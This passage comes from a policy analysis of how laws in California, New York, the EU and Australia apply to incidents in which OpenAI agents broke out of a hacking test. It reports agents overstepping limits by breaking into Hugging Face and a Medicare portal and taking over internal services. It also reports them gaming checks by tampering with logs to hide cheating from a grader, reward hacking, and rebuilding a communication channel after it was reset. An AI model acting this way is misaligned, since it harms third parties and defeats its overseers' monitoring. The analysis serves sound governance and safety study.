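How quickly governments responded depended largely on whether they already had the powers they needed. Australia ordered a review of old systems within days, and the Commission moved against X within about a month. The Commerce Department needed no new law to stop Anthropic in June. Measures that required a new statute took between nine months and well over a year, if they have happened at all. Governments can therefore respond sooner when an incident is described in a way that fits an existing power. Cyber security agencies have had two decades to acquire such powers, but a ministry that wants to order a change in how a company trains a model has almost no existing powers to use.

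The companies' nationality also matters, and all four agent incidents came from American companies. The US government could withdraw a model from the market in a day, while Australia had to rely on an apology and a promise. This probably explains two of the stranger items on the Australian lists. The review proposes that frontier developers set up in Australia, and the committee wants early access to models they train there. Both make sense for a country that has no power over a company in San Francisco. They also work against the tougher proposals, because a government that wants data centres has a reason to regulate their owners lightly.

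If a Chinese model had committed the same break-in, ministers would probably have talked about espionage and restricted the company without waiting for a review. The attention that the American centre for AI standards paid to DeepSeek's nationality suggests the same. No such case is public, so this is speculation.

Lobbying may also have played a part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian committee in early October that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. Three weeks earlier OpenAI had published its own framework for reporting misalignment, so a similar legal duty would require little extra work from it and would bind its competitors. Five weeks later the review recommended that the government consider such a duty. Kwon's support may have made no difference, since the prime minister was already furious about the delay and Canberra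 was working on international reporting standards. But the angry government, the embarrassed company and the security agencies could all accept reporting, which may best explain why it is near the top of the list. The criminal offence did not have the same broad support. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who wants executives to be criminally liable, argued that the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". For now the offence is something for the Attorney-General's Department to consider.

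## Would the rules each description suggests have prevented the incidents?

Suppose that, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, governments had passed every rule the three frames suggest, and everyone had obeyed them. The test for misdirected rules is then whether each rule would have covered the event, whether it would have helped, and whether it addresses the main cause. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases suit this test because both have dated records of who knew what.

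The frames favour these rules:

- *Security breach*: minimum standards of defence, deadlines for reporting an intrusion, and limits on how much hacking a released model will do.
- *Alignment failure*: independent tests of how a model behaves, scrutiny of what its training rewards, and controls on models that a developer uses only in-house.
- *Company conduct*: liability for the harm a model does, penalties for carelessness, and a duty to disclose.

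Some of these rules already exist. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration made American companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. In the summer of 2026, California and the EU already required developers to report certain incidents. Whether those duties covered the two cases depends on how each law defines an incident.

### Four kinds of "critical safety incident"

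California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it was in force for both break-ins. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act defines these incidents the same way but sets a 72-hour deadline (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

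The definition has four parts, and an event has to fit only one of them.

| What happened | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and death or injury results | No | No |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Control lost, nobody hurt | Control arguably lost, nobody hurt |
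| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Almost certainly not |

The first three categories all require serious harm. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not trigger a report until somebody got hurt. According to an official analysis by the California Legislature, one amendment to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Legislators had therefore considered a broader definition and dropped it months before any of these incidents.

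Only the fourth part could have covered Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took it apart in the week after OpenAI's admission and concluded that the answer was unclear. It has three conditions:

1. *Deception.* In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August OpenAI's technical report disclosed that they sometimes tampered with their own outputs and logs, to stop the automatic grader from noticing that they had cheated. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and said that the tampering did not affect the records its graders and monitors ultimately see. A failed deception is still a deception, but a lawyer could argue that a grader only marks the work and so is neither a control nor a monitor.
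2. *The exception for tests.* KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reads the exception too broadly, since it covers only a test designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception probably does not apply.
3. *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model does, and its list includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both. A developer could still say that breaking into one company is a long way from killing 50 people.

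The state decided the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, before OpenAI disclosed the tampering, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that an official can't tell whether a model deceived its developer until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

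The Medicare incident is an easier case. The agent was doing an ordinary research task, so the exception for tests is irrelevant, but nobody has shown that it deceived OpenAI, and reading files of health statistics hardly raises the risk of mass death. If the law had applied, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 27 August, four weeks before the Australian public heard about the incident. The report would also have gone to an emergency office in California, which SB 53 doesn't require to tell a foreign government.

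SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. The public may never see these reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 does cover internal use elsewhere. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, including models that get around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of that risk. The drafters had therefore considered the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they let developers choose their own thresholds for it and set a much higher bar for reporting an actual case.

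### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act uses a different term with a similar weakness. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of a serious incident, under which an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
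- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't count. Neither break-in killed anyone or shut down infrastructure. The third result might apply to the Hugging Face break-in if the agents had read personal data that EU law protects, but the closest they came was using its users' login credentials. The fourth is hard to apply, although Hugging Face did have to rebuild some of its machines. None of the four seems to fit the Medicare break-in.

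The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more useful here. It is voluntary, but OpenAI signed all of it. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* says developers have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure and ten to report a death. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline comes closest to fitting both cases.

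Two limits in the Act could still exempt OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules for both reasons. That is persuasive for the unreleased research model, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

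The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test inside Hugging Face's systems took place in such conditions. OpenAI would reply that it had planned a simulation. The code of practice is broader than the Act. Its commitments on serious incidents cover a model's whole life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but a fine would still have to be based on the Act.

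OpenAI's handling of the German wiki suggests that a rule's wording may matter less than the threat of a fine. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. Neither side has said which obligation the report was meant to meet, and the Commission would not say when it received the report. By September the Commission could fine OpenAI, and a company that faces a large fine has good reason to report a doubtful case.

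### A definition that fits the last incident

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until after Newsom signed it. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models in training and testing and to require monitoring for behaviour that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

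A rule based on OpenAI's wording would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and probably the Medicare one, where the agent read non-public files. It would have missed the wiki incident, because the wiki had no security controls to bypass. Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they broke into OpenAI's own systems. That was the most useful warning, but the rule would have missed it too, because OpenAI is not a third party.

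OpenAI's technical report gives the date of that warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July and inside Hugging Face on 11 July.

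If the law had covered break-ins at the developer itself, the reports would have been due on these dates.

| Deadline | Counting from 27 June | Counting from 5 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 8 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 2 July | 10 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 20 July |

The shorter deadlines fall before the break-in, but to prevent it the regulator would have had to read the report and order a halt within days, which seems optimistic. California's two dates both fall after the agents were inside Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe, and by 20 July it was working out that its own agents were responsible.

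A reporting duty would therefore have done little to stop this break-in. It might have helped with the next one, since a regulator that receives many reports can spot a pattern. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their collisions to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used those reports to check the press-based AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The paper concluded that press reports alone could not reliably show the risk. The car rule applies during testing and covers collisions that aren't catastrophes, so it is a better model for AI than the definition in SB 53.

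### Which rules reach which causes

Several things went wrong in each case. The table compares the main contributing factors with the rules each frame favours. "Indirectly" means that a rule gives the developer a reason to make a fix but does not require any particular one.

| Factor | Where it mattered | Security-breach rules | Alignment-failure rules | Company-conduct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
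| Training rewarded finishing the task by any route | Hugging Face, perhaps Medicare | No | Yes: scrutiny of training | Indirectly |
| Safeguards switched off for the test | Hugging Face | No: limits cover released models | Yes: control over internal use | Indirectly |
| Weak containment | Hugging Face | Yes, if standards cover test systems | Partly: control over internal use | Indirectly |
| Slow detection | Both | Yes: monitoring standards | Yes: monitoring of behaviour | Indirectly |
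| Late disclosure | Medicare | Only if the event counts as a breach | Only if misalignment is reportable | Yes: penalties for delay |
| The victim's own weaknesses | Both | Yes: minimum defences | No | No |

Counting the cells would be a poor way to choose a frame, because one fix can be enough to prevent an incident. Better containment at OpenAI would by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have done little to prevent the Medicare incident, because an agent researching public spending needs internet access.

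Breach rules usually require victims to protect themselves. Hugging Face has since closed the flaws the agents used, and now has alerts that can reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Those are sensible repairs, and a rule requiring them earlier might have kept the agents out. But the agents were looking for test answers wherever they could find them, and OpenAI found that they had also used strangers' accounts on four other services. A minimum standard for the developer's test systems would protect all of these victims.

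Safeguards are harder to regulate, because OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on won't learn what the model can do once somebody removes them. OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have flagged the hacking exercises as unsafe, in which case there would have been nothing to measure. A law against testing without safeguards would prevent this kind of incident, but nobody would learn how dangerous a model is without them.

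Liability looks weak here because the provable losses were small. The fines are small too. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and New York's law allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, which almost certainly cost more than $1 million, so something other than California's fines must have persuaded it to stop.

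Criminal law also has a gap, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, told KQED that the same act by a foreign state would probably have been a crime under that law. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence that would avoid the problem, because it depends on a company's precautions.

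### The defenders who were locked out

One security rule, limiting what released models will do, hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Early on, its staff gave leading commercial models records of the attack and asked for an analysis. The models' safety filters blocked the requests, because a list of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim.

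Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, no stolen credentials left the company.

The attacking models had no such filters, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that the victim couldn't use OpenAI's models against an attack by OpenAI's models, and thought that limits meant to make people safer might be doing the opposite. The rule fails the three-part test badly in this incident, because it prevented nothing, since it did not apply to the attackers, and it got in the way of the people cleaning up.

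There is still a reasonable defence of the limits. They exist to stop criminals from using released models, and an accident in a laboratory is little evidence of how well they do that. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its model, as Platformer points out, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Platformer concedes that open models helped defenders this time but says a downloadable model with the strongest hacking abilities might help attackers more. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

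The harm to the defenders is also easy to exaggerate. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese model to detect the attack and understand its scope. By the company's own account, its existing systems had already detected the intrusion, and the filters interfered only with the later analysis. The Chinese model then worked well as a substitute. Most victims lack the skill or hardware to run such a model and would have been much worse off.

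OpenAI's remedy was to add Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models. This exempts known defenders from the limit while keeping it for everyone else. The exemption can come too late, because an organisation usually discovers that it needs access in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face was added after the intrusion was over. It advises others to choose a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

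The episode also gave the industry an argument for open models. Within days of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer calls it mostly a lobbying effort, launched while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The story of blocked defenders was true and helped the alliance's case, but it would have helped just as much if the filters had delayed Hugging Face by only ten minutes.

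### Stronger walls or better training?

The case for putting security first is that engineers already know how to do it. They can cut a model's test machine off from the internet, put two independent barriers around it and watch the traffic without settling what the model's goals are. Inspectors can check whether the barriers exist. OpenAI has promised to take all these measures, most of which are ordinary good practice. If legislators could pass only one rule in 2026, a containment standard for hacking tests would probably be the best choice, because it would have stopped the worst of the four incidents.

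But a barrier doesn't remove the reason for the behaviour. Küsters points out that after OpenAI reset the channel its agents had been using to share notes, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. On this view, fixing a particular flaw matters less than whether the system finds another way to do the same thing. OpenAI's figures also support this, since agents were more likely to join the break-in the harder the task was and the longer they worked on it. These agents rarely gave up, so a barrier would have to stop many attempts.

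Alignment rules target the cause of an AI's misbehaviour. In one training exercise, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found the original, copied it exactly and collected the reward, which reinforced that behaviour. A rule requiring developers to find and correct such rewards would protect future victims, however weak their defences.

The trouble is that nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model is aligned, for at least three reasons:

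- The result depends on the setup, as the hundredfold drop in attacks under ordinary product software showed. A test of the product would have passed the models, while a test of the bare model would have failed them.
- The line between cheating and cleverness is blurred. OpenAI says that most of the cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and that finding shortcuts is sometimes what users want.
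- Reading a model's written reasoning is less reliable than it sounds. Küsters cites research in which models mostly disclosed their cheating less than 20% of the time, and other work suggesting that training against such disclosures teaches models to hide their intentions.

The third problem was not the main one at Hugging Face, where the agents were quite open in their reasoning. Küsters argues that the difficulty was finding the relevant passages among millions. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day early, which partly answers this, but the company had improved its methods after learning what to look for. An alarm did go off on 27 June, but staff decided to let the test run. Better measurement would not have changed that decision unless staff also had a rule for how to respond to the result.

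Alignment rules can be written before a perfect test exists. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it could count how often the models had cheated and probed their surroundings, and could see both rising. Anyone with access to those records could have made the same count in the spring. But there is no agreed standard, including how high a number is too high and who gets to check it. OpenAI has since promised thresholds for stepping in during training, but it could also change them because it sets them itself.

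### Combining the rules

OpenAI's plan after the break-in covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so the company with the most information about the causes did not choose between the frames. Legislators could do the same, but a law that only combines three lists of rules would be expensive and might still miss the points where one failure led to another.

It would be easier to link the rules, so that a developer could switch off safeguards for a test only inside stronger barriers and with live monitoring. That needs no theory of alignment, and it puts the strictest precautions where a model is least restrained. A rule on when to stop would help even more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If a rule like that had applied on 27 June, the tests would probably have stopped two weeks before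 the agents reached Hugging Face.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, believes it would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress when he said so, and his claim is only partly convincing. OpenAI could already stop the test and decided not to, so requiring a way to shut the model down would have changed little. Auditors, if they had come at the right time, might have noticed that serious alerts did not lead anyone to stop a test.

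The frames also overlap on investigation. Küsters recommends copying aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in was much narrower. Mission Local reports that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. They could describe the models' behaviour in detail but say little about the company's conduct, so anyone relying on their report would lean towards the alignment frame.

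Penalties can discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Much of the public evidence comes from companies that chose to publish it, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack after the company had admitted it. The investigation may be justified, but a rival that has never checked its own records for such incidents has no reason to start. Arnold and Llerena propose a brief first notice followed by a fuller report, with the option of combining reports anonymously. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by failing to look for incidents.

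Developers shouldn't be the only source of reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Outsiders also found the wiki posts, and Hugging Face raised the first public alarm about its own case. California and New York both sensibly let members of the public submit reports, but the narrow definition of a critical safety incident makes this provision mostly ineffective. A volunteer who found thousands of strange posts on a forum would have to show that they met that definition.

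Most of these ideas start from Hugging Face, the most dramatic case, and rules designed around it would miss the Medicare incident. That incident didn't involve a hacking test, so a rule about switching off safeguards would not have applied. A rule triggered by what an agent does, such as entering a system without permission, would have covered both cases, whatever the developer had asked the agent to do. OpenAI's plan goes some way toward this, since its goal is to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools. A legal duty would have to require the same monitoring and set a deadline for telling both the regulator and the system's owner, because Services Australia could not protect a portal it did not know an agent had entered.
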